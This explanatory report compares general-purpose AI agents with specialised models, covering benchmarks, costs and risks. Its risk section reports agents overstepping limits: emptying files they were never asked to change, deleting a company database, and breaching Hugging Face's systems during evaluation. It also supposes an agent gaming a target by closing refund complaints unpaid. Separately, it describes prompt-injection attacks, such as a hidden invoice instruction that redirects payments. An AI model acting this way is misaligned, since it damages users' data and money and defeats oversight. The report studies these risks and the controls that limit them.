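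General systems overtook specialised ones in mathematics too. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 of 42 points. Experts had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, and the systems ran for two to three days. A year later, a version of Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, working in ordinary language within the contest's 4.5-hour limit (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*).

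OpenAI's model also solved five of the six problems in 2025, although Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that only Google had officially entered. The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025) describes both as general-purpose reasoning models, but Google had given its model extra training on theorem proving, a collection of good solutions, and hints for IMO problems.

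In 2026, models from Huawei and Xiaohongshu got perfect scores at a top maths contest, which only seven of the 666 human contestants managed. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* also reports that an investor got full marks using four other systems, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Medicine

In medicine, comparisons of general and specialised models conflict. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* reports an early result in which Medprompt, a set of prompting methods, let a general model match or beat models with special medical training on standard tests. Two recent studies compared general models with OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that general models did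 better. But *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that doctors preferred OpenEvidence.

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the real questions | A ChatGPT service for an organisation | OpenEvidence |
| Number of real questions | 100 | 620 |
| Judges | 12 doctors from one institution | 149 doctors from 36 US states |
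| Method | Scored each answer separately | Compared two answers at a time |

Each study used questions that doctors had originally put to one kind of tool, and that kind of tool won. Doctors may ask a chatbot different things than they ask a medical reference tool, so each set of questions may have favoured the kind of tool it came from. But this can't be the whole explanation, because both studies also used HealthBench, a public set of health questions, and still disagreed. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's wins exceeded its losses by 25 percentage points on its own users' questions and by 14 points on HealthBench.

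Both studies are open to question. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports OpenEvidence's complaint that Vishwanath and colleagues had asked for access to its system to build a competing product. The researchers stand by their results and say they made the required disclosures. OpenEvidence collected the data for the study that favoured it and paid the doctors who took part. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 doctors it emailed completed the evaluation. Spichak also notes the lack of evidence on whether either kind of tool improves patients' health. One doctor he interviewed looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and uses a general model for difficult cases.

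*Medmarks* (2026) compared medical language models with the general models they were built from, and found that medical training improved results on most datasets. But a newer or larger general model can easily outweigh that gain. On *LiveMedBench* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, well ahead of every medical model tested. MedGemma 27B, Google's medical model, scored 5.9%, about the same as the general Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* also found general models ahead, but warns that this does not show medical training to be ineffective, because the models differed in size and generation.

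Which type of model does better also depends on the task. In *PsychiatryBench*, the medical model MedGemma beat nearly all general models at classifying specific disorders, but scored 82% on treatment plans and 88% on sequences of linked questions, where the best general models reached about 96%. Its main advantage is cost. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* estimates that the smallest MedGemma has one five-hundredth the computing cost of the most expensive model in its comparison.

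### Proteins and weather

General models remain far behind specialised ones at predicting the shape of a protein. *Calpha* (Liu, Shi et al., 2026) asked four leading chat models to write the coordinates of a protein's atoms from its sequence, without tools. It scored the results by TM-score, on which 1 means a perfect match with the real structure.

| System | Average TM-score |
|---|---|
| Random chain | 0.14 to 0.15 |
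| Four chat models without tools | 0.15 to 0.22 |
| ESMFold, a specialised model | 0.76 to 0.91 |
| OpenDDE, a specialised model, with data on related proteins | 0.87 to 0.96 |

The ranges for the specialised models cover averages on three test sets, while the chat models attempted a sample of shorter proteins. The gap between the two groups' results is too large for this mismatch to matter much. But an agent asked to predict a structure would normally run a program like ESMFold, so the test mainly shows that the agent needs such a program.

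Liu and colleagues also tried to build the ability into a language model by connecting Qwen3.5-9B to a folding model. The combination scored between 0.64 and 0.90 and did worse on long proteins than a similar folding model that received the protein data directly. Protein training lowered the language model's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 77% to 70%.

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 42.5% at designing new proteins without tools, up from 32.0% for Claude Opus 4.8, but gives no score for a specialised model.

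The division of labour is similar in weather forecasting. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), no language-model agent matches GraphCast, GenCast and other specialised AI models at predicting quantities such as temperature and wind. Agents help people interpret warnings and decide how to respond. In *AFDBench* (2026), a language model turns the numerical forecast into the written discussion a meteorologist would produce. Both fields have large stores of measurements and a fixed form of output, which probably explains much of the specialised models' lead.

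### Small models inside agents

An agent's work also includes repetitive steps, such as extracting a date or choosing a category. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025) argues that small models should do most of these steps. It defines a small model as one that can run on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant under about 10 billion parameters. The researchers work at Nvidia, which sells AI chips, and some of their evidence comes from Nvidia's own models and software.

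Belcak and colleagues argue that harnesses already restrict a large model to a few narrow jobs with strict output formats, and that a small model can learn such a job from 10,000 to 100,000 logged examples. Serving a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. They estimate that small models could reliably handle 60% of the model calls in MetaGPT, an agent system for writing software, 40% in Open Operator and 70% in Cradle. They based these estimates on their judgement of how the three systems work, and did not test them by replacing the calls and measuring the results.

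Suppose an agent moves 60% of its calls from a large model to a small one that costs a twentieth as much per call. If all calls previously cost the same, the bill falls by 57%. But small differences in accuracy compound over many steps. If the large model gets 99% of steps right and the small one 98%, giving the small model 24 steps of a 40-step run lowers the success rate from 67% to 52%. If a run on the large model alone costs €1, the mixed agent is still cheaper per success, at €0.82 instead of €1.49, but someone has to find and repair 48 failures in every 100 runs instead of 33.

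Belcak and colleagues discuss three objections:

- Larger models of the same generation understand language better, even on narrow tasks. They reply that extra training can close the gap and that agents can divide work into steps simple enough for a small model.
- A large shared service may be cheaper in practice, because a company's own small model sits idle part of the time and needs staff to maintain it. They concede that this depends on the case and that the question is open.
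- The industry has invested so heavily in large models that it may stay with them. They accept this as a possibility.

The first reply depends on dividing the task well, which is often the hard part of a long task. The million-step puzzle described earlier supports this reply, since a small model completed every move with the help of voting, but people had supplied the strategy. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiment, by contrast, larger models stayed accurate for more steps even though each step was simple.

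In *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, a model with 0.1 billion parameters, trained on one hospital's data, sorted patients' requests better than both a general model with 7 billion parameters and a medical language model. Neither larger model had trained on the hospital's categories, so the result shows the value of local examples more than that of small size. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) recommends using small models by default, with a large one as a fallback for difficult cases.

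### Fixed workflows and agents

More structure can make a general model more accurate. In *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (2026), models had to describe a factory scheduling problem mathematically and then write working code to solve it.

| Design | Correct description | Correct description and working code |
|---|---|---|
| One direct request to the model | 68.5% | 14.8% |
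| Single agent | 77.8% | 33.3% |
| Workflow with several agents | 77.8% | 59.3% |

The workflow made far fewer coding mistakes than the single agent, though both interpreted the problems equally well. The workflow used 66% more tokens per run but about 7% fewer per correct result.

Extra steps don't always improve results enough to justify their cost. *When Do Agents Help?* (2026) compared a direct request, an agent, and an agent followed by an audit on matching passages in classical texts with their translations. The agent cost 1.8 times as much as the direct request, and the agent with an audit cost 5.2 times as much. On passages that people had already prepared, the agent made fewer errors than the direct request, but the benefit of the audit was not statistically clear. On whole published documents, which were harder to process, both the agent and the audit brought large gains.

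*Do More Agents Help?* (2026) points out that a workflow can also help on one kind of task but do harm across a wider range. List prices are a poor guide to cost, according to *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026), because models differ in how many tokens and calls they use. Cost also depends on discounts for text the model has already processed. Without such a discount, the agent that matched translations would have cost about $8 instead of about $2.

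Specific instructions can provide some of the same structure. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) tested an agent on 12 tasks, using both brief instructions and specific ones that named the files and formats. The agent passed more checkpoints with the specific instructions, at about the same cost.

### The value and cost of generality

A general agent is most useful when nobody can list the subtasks in advance. Suppose a company moves its billing to a new system and Swiss refunds start failing. The agent can read an error message in German, find the relevant bank rule, correct the code and write to the finance department. It can also call a fraud-scoring model to check whether the failed refunds look suspicious.

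*Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* (2026) tested this combination by having general models operate Rosetta, a specialised protein design program. At least 85% of the leading models' actions in Rosetta ran successfully, while a smaller model did worse. The specialised design models in the comparison had negligible computing costs compared with the agents, so an agent that uses such models as tools spends most of its budget on deciding what to do. The agent can't correct a specialised model's internal mistakes, so it can only change the inputs, choose another tool or reject the result.

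An agent that chooses its own steps is harder to test than a fixed workflow. A workflow with ten fixed steps has one path, and engineers can test each step separately. An agent that chooses among four actions at each of ten steps has more than a million possible paths, and may take different ones on repeated runs. It also uses tokens to work out a path that the workflow already contains.

A general agent can need more or less upkeep than a specialised system. If the payments provider renames a field, an engineer may have to rewrite the workflow, and a new category of refund may mean retraining a small model. A general agent may adapt to both changes without help. But when its supplier replaces the underlying model, the company has to test the agent again, even if the company's own work hasn't changed.

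One way to reduce these costs is to let an agent find a solution and then turn it into a workflow. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) proposes this for computer failures in large organisations. When an agent has fixed the same kind of failure several times, the system converts its method into a program that needs no language model and keeps the agent available for new problems. This saves tokens on every repeat, but someone still has to notice when a change elsewhere makes the stored method wrong.

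### An example with 1,000 cases

Suppose a company has to decide 1,000 refund requests. A specialised system handles 80% of them with 99.5% accuracy and passes the rest to people. A general agent attempts all of them with 93% accuracy. Human review costs €10 per case and is always correct. Both systems' running costs are small enough to ignore.

| | Specialised system | General agent |
|---|---|---|
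| Correct automatic decisions | 796 | 930 |
| Errors | 4 | 70 |
| Cases left to people | 200 | 0 |
| Total cost if an error costs €10 | €2,040 | €700 |
| Total cost if an error costs €100 | €2,400 | €7,000 |

The general agent completes more cases, but it also makes 66 more errors. If an error costs $E$, the two options cost the same when

$$200 \times 10 + 4E = 70E$$

which gives $E \approx €30$. The agent is cheaper below that price and the specialised system above it. If the agent costs €0.50 per case to run and the specialised system almost nothing, the break-even price falls to about €23.

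The company could also combine them by giving the agent only the 200 cases that the specialised system passes on. These are probably harder than average. Suppose the agent gets 75% of them right and 97.5% of the other 800, which is consistent with 93% overall. The combination then makes 946 correct decisions and 54 errors, so it costs less than using the agent alone, whatever the cost of an error. Leaving the 200 cases to people is still cheaper if an error costs more than €40.

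The specialised system's advantage depends on how well it recognises cases it can't handle. If it treated 50 of the 200 unusual cases as ordinary ones and got half of them wrong, it would make 29 errors instead of 4. At €100 per error, the total cost would rise from €2,400 to €4,400. The agent could also pass doubtful cases to people, but in the repeated-run tests described earlier, agents' stated confidence often didn't show where they had made mistakes.

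The specialised system also costs money to build. At €100 per error, the system as originally described saves €4,600 per 1,000 cases compared with the agent alone. If it costs €30,000 to build, it pays for itself after about 6,500 cases. A company that changes its refund rules every 3,000 cases, and has to rebuild most of the system each time, would do better to have people check the agent's decisions instead of building the system.

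## How the risks of general-purpose agents and specialised models differ

In the refund example in the previous section, we treated every error as equally serious. In practice, how serious an error can be depends on what the system can do. A specialised refund system can only approve a request, reject it or pass it on, so its worst mistake is a wrong refund. A general-purpose agent with the same job and access to email, files and the customer database could also send bank details to a stranger or delete every refund record.

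| Question | General-purpose agent | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| What can it do? | Anything its tools and permissions allow | Produce one kind of output, such as a score |
| How bad is an error? | Anything from trivial to permanent | Usually one wrong decision, which may still be serious |
| Can testers cover its whole range of use? | No | Often every possible output, but rarely every input |
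| What must people review? | Its actions as well as its results | Mainly its results |
| Can hostile text redirect it? | Yes, if it reads outside material | It may give a wrong output, but it can't take a new kind of action |
| Can people misuse it? | Yes, for many purposes | Rarely in most fields, but seriously in a few, such as biology |
| Do many users share one failure? | Yes, because most agents run on a few models | Yes, if one product dominates its field |

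A fixed workflow falls between the two columns, depending on the tools its steps can use.

### Harm from general-purpose agents

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a filter can block harmful text before anyone reads it but can't undo an agent's actions, such as deleting a file or sending an email. One agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concludes that agents' failures can do more harm than those of other AI systems because people have fewer chances to intervene. It also finds that no combination of methods yet makes general-purpose AI reliable enough for critical uses.

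An agent can also do damage while completing its task, which a success rate doesn't reveal. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 150 coding tasks that ask for nothing harmful. In one, the agent has to write a script that appends one file to another without adding the same content again when rerun. An agent met that condition by emptying the second file, which the user had not asked it to change. One hidden test checks whether the agent completed the task, and another checks for the damage.

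Four leading agents completed 95% of the tasks on average, but only 37% without the damage. The share completed with damage ranged from 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 72% for Claude Opus 4.8.

These rates don't apply to ordinary work, because Chen and colleagues kept only tasks on which an earlier agent had done the damage. A model reworded each task up to five times until that happened, and the researchers then chose the 150 best of 1,046 results. By comparison, GPT-5.2 broke a rule in about 5% of the airline tasks described earlier. Some of the damage is also debatable. For example, the emptied file's content survives in the merged file, so some users might not mind. But the test does show that stronger models also do damage on many of the tasks where the weaker models used to build it did.

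The measured rate also depends on what counts as a violation. *HAS-Bench* (2026) lists five kinds of unsafe action:

- carrying out a sensitive operation, such as a payment, without the user's confirmation
- changing a critical system without authorisation
- leaking private information
- breaking the rules of the domain
- going beyond the agent's role or the user's request

One unsafe action is enough to fail a run, even if the agent later repairs the damage. *SABER* (2026), a test of coding agents, likewise counts a run as harmful if the agent objects to the task only after doing the damage.

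Under such rules, the length of the run matters a great deal. If each of an agent's actions independently has a 0.5% chance of being unsafe, about 7% of 15-step runs will contain at least one unsafe action, as will 18% of 40-step runs and 63% of 200-step runs. *ANCHOR* (2026) criticises existing safety benchmarks for using artificial harms and short tasks, such as the 15-step tasks in OS-Harm. It bases its own tasks on legal cases.

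#### What developers disclose

Buyers can learn little about these risks in advance. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 widely used general-purpose agents up to the end of 2025. It found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact. The developers of 25 agents had disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 agents had no information about outside testing. Only four agents had safety documentation for the agent itself and not just for the underlying model.

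Missing information doesn't prove that a developer ran no tests. The Index also excludes agents built for a single domain, so it can't show whether their developers disclose more than developers of general-purpose agents.

#### Hostile instructions

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. Staufer and colleagues found documented weaknesses of this kind in two of five browser agents. Security researchers showed that Perplexity's Comet could execute text on a malicious web page as a command.

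Suppose the billing agent reads a supplier's invoice that contains a hidden instruction to change the supplier's account number. If the agent follows the instruction and can edit payment details, the next payment goes to the attacker. A fraud-scoring model that receives only amounts, dates and countries would not receive the instruction. A fraudster may still evade detection by splitting one large payment into several small ones, but the direct result is only a wrong score.

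#### Failures that many users share

Nearly all the agents in the Index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so an outage or a faulty update can affect many products at once. Agents built on the same model may also make the same mistakes, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little evidence of this so far from agents in use.

Shared mistakes especially weaken checks. If two independent reviewers each miss 10% of faulty changes, together they miss only 1%. If both reviewers are agents that run on the same model and miss the same faults, the second adds nothing. But relying on a few models also helps evaluators, who can focus on those models.

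### Why reliability can make misuse more effective

As calculated earlier, raising an agent's accuracy per step from 98% to 99.9% raises its success rate over 40 steps from 45% to 96%. That is about 50 more successes in every 100 runs, whether the task is the billing move or a fraud that takes 40 steps.

The same applies to a badly chosen goal. Suppose a manager tells an agent to reduce the number of open refund complaints to zero. An unreliable agent might close a few complaints without paying the refunds and then get stuck. A reliable one could close them all this way, and the manager might not notice that customers weren't paid because the number looks right.

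For a short time, AI's unreliability gave some protection against cyberattacks. TechInformed's coverage of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* emphasised that AI could not yet reliably carry out attacks from start to finish without people. In summer 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) describes the breach as a case that combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

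Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" in a broader sense that includes keeping harm within limits. An agent that reliably refuses to commit fraud and asks about ambiguous goals is safer, but a higher completion rate doesn't show that an agent does either.

### Risks of specialised models

A specialised model can fail on inputs outside its domain. For example, an image classifier may make mistakes when the lighting or background changes. Unless its designers have added a check for unfamiliar inputs, the model returns an answer that looks like any other. A fraud model trained on European card payments would still produce scores if the company using it started selling in Japan, but those scores might predict fraud poorly.

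People may also trust such a model too much, especially if it is usually right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. In a clinical study, after several months of using AI for diagnosis, doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it.

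Trusting a good model too much can cancel out its benefit. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases. A careful reviewer who catches 90% of the errors lets 10 through. If the reviewer comes to rely on the model and catches only half, 50 get through.

In a few fields, even a narrow output can be dangerous. A model that designs molecules might help someone design a poison, though it can't delete a database. In one early demonstration, researchers made trivial changes to a tool built to make molecules less toxic and used it to make them more toxic.

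The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found high potential for misuse in 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools. Of the tools with high misuse potential, 61.5% were fully open source. Another study found that only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards. Developers of general-purpose models have done more to safeguard theirs, and several released models in 2025 with extra filters because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

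These figures measure only the potential for attacks. AI-generated designs often fail in the laboratory, and an attacker still needs materials, equipment and skill. But general-purpose models may reduce the need for skill. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of experts on a test of troubleshooting virology procedures.

### How Utah's acne pilot limits risk

A pilot that began in Utah in October 2026 lets an AI system prescribe acne treatments to adults without an office visit. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system, made by Nolla Health, uses photographs of the face and structured clinical data to choose only from preapproved treatments. It can't prescribe oral medicines and doesn't cover severe acne. Its likely errors are therefore prescribing an unsuitable cream or missing a condition that needs a doctor's attention.

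Review by physicians decreases in three stages:

| Patients | Review |
|---|---|
| First 100 | A physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it |
| Up to the 500th | The AI issues prescriptions, and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day |
| Later patients | A physician reviews a sample every week |

The first two stages are good at finding common errors but not rare ones. Suppose each patient gets one prescription and physicians recognise every mistake. If one prescription in 100 is unsuitable, there is a 63% chance that at least one appears among the first 100 patients. If the rate is one in 1,000, the chance is only 10% for the first 100 patients and 39% for the first 500. The short list of treatments is the main protection against rare errors, because it limits how much harm any one prescription can do.

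The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months and covers only the services in the company's proposal. Any change to the proposal needs written approval signed by all parties. The company's terms of service cannot exclude its liability for harm caused by the AI's output. However, the agreement can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the app may count as a medical device, which raises the question of whether it needed federal approval.

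Nolla Health says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. An earlier Utah pilot, which lets an AI system from Doctronic renew prescriptions for 191 common drugs, gives reason for caution about such figures. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported in January that, according to Doctronic's data, the AI's recommendations had matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases.

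In the pilot's first five months, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Counting a second physician's approval raised the share to 97%. The January figure may use a different measure, and Doctronic's own physicians supplied the later results. In April, the state's medical licensing board, which had learned of the pilot only after it started, called for its immediate suspension.

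### Arguments for and against building agents

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI could take the form of a large collection of services instead of a general agent. Together, the services could do everything such an agent could, including developing new services. Each would have a bounded task, with limited time and resources. A service can still have broad knowledge. A translation system, for example, has to know about law, cooking and football, but it only translates. Utah's acne system fits this model well.

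Gwern Branwen had already argued the opposite in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, later updated). One argument is that a tool that waits for a person to approve each action is slower than an agent, so competition pushes companies to remove the person. The other is that agency makes a system more capable, because a system that chooses its own experiments, data and computations learns more than one that only answers questions.

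Later developments partly support Branwen. Today's leading models learn to use tools and work in loops, and even the Utah pilot moves from approval before each prescription to occasional checks afterwards. But the best weather models still only produce forecasts, and legal limits can hold despite competitive pressure, as Utah's limits on Nolla Health show. An agent can also be useful without having every possible permission.

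In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues proposed another alternative, a "Scientist AI" that would develop theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities, but would have no goals of its own. It could help with research or block an agent's action if the estimated risk of harm is too high. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such systems as a research direction and a possible extra layer of oversight.

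Such a guard would have to be very accurate. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, ten of them harmful. A guard that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones stops nine of the ten, but it also blocks about 1,000 harmless actions. Branwen's argument also applies here, since a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out each answer.

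Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues take a narrower position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They argue that risks to people grow as users hand over more control, and that systems able to write and run their own code beyond preset limits should not be developed. They accept agents that people keep some control over. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that Soviet missiles were heading for North America and people found the error by checking other sources.

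That kind of check requires time and independent information. Research on overtrust suggests that a person who has to approve 200 actions a day may stop reading them. Staufer and colleagues found that users of Comet and of Browser Use's agent could not easily intervene once a task had started.

Others believe ordinary controls can make general agents safe enough. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that organisations can control AI with established methods such as monitoring, fail-safes and giving each system only the access it needs. Limits on access are especially useful because they don't depend on the model's judgement. If a payment tool allows at most 50 refunds a day of up to €100 each, an agent can't lose more than €5,000 a day through that tool, even if the agent is confused, hijacked or pursuing the wrong goal.

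An agent can still do harm within its permissions. The agent that emptied the second file in *VeriHarm-Bench* needed access to the files to do its job. Companies can also set the wrong limits. PocketOS didn't know that its access token allowed deletions, and the UN panel concluded that the Hugging Face breach involved neglect of basic cybersecurity. The case for limited permissions is therefore strongest when a job needs few tools and its actions are easy to undo, and weakest for open-ended work, where an agent needs broad access to be useful.

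### When narrow services together act like a general agent

Suppose a company has five narrow services: one reads customers' emails, one looks up their records, one scores fraud risk, one pays refunds and one writes replies. Together they may carry the risks of a general agent, depending on how the company connects them.

In one design, the specialised models always run in the same order. The email reader passes on only an order number and an amount, and the payment service rejects any refund above €100. A customer who hides instructions in an email might get one undeserved refund. Engineers can test each connection, and nothing in the email can make the system look up someone else's record.

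In another design, a language model reads the full email and decides which service to use next. The sender could then instruct the model to look up other customers and include their addresses in the reply. If the model complied, the system would leak private data even though each service worked as designed. This design combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out, which the software developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta".

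The second design recreates most of a general agent's risks, although each part is still narrow. It can choose its own sequence of actions, it is hard to test, and hostile text can redirect it. If all the language services run on the same model, they may also share its faults. This is a problem for Drexler's proposal, which relies on differences between services to stop them from failing together or colluding.

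Combining systems can create a risk that none of them had alone. General-purpose agents can now operate specialised biological tools through ordinary conversation, so people with less training can use these tools. A tool without safeguards may have been relatively safe because few people knew how to use it, and an agent can remove that barrier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there is little research on how much easier agents make these tools to use, or how much this adds to the overall risk.

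In the second refund design, the payment service still rejects amounts above €100, whatever the language model outputs. To prevent the leak as well, the company could restrict the lookup service to the record of the customer who wrote the email. The agent could then still choose its own steps, but it couldn't reveal other customers' addresses because it couldn't look them up.
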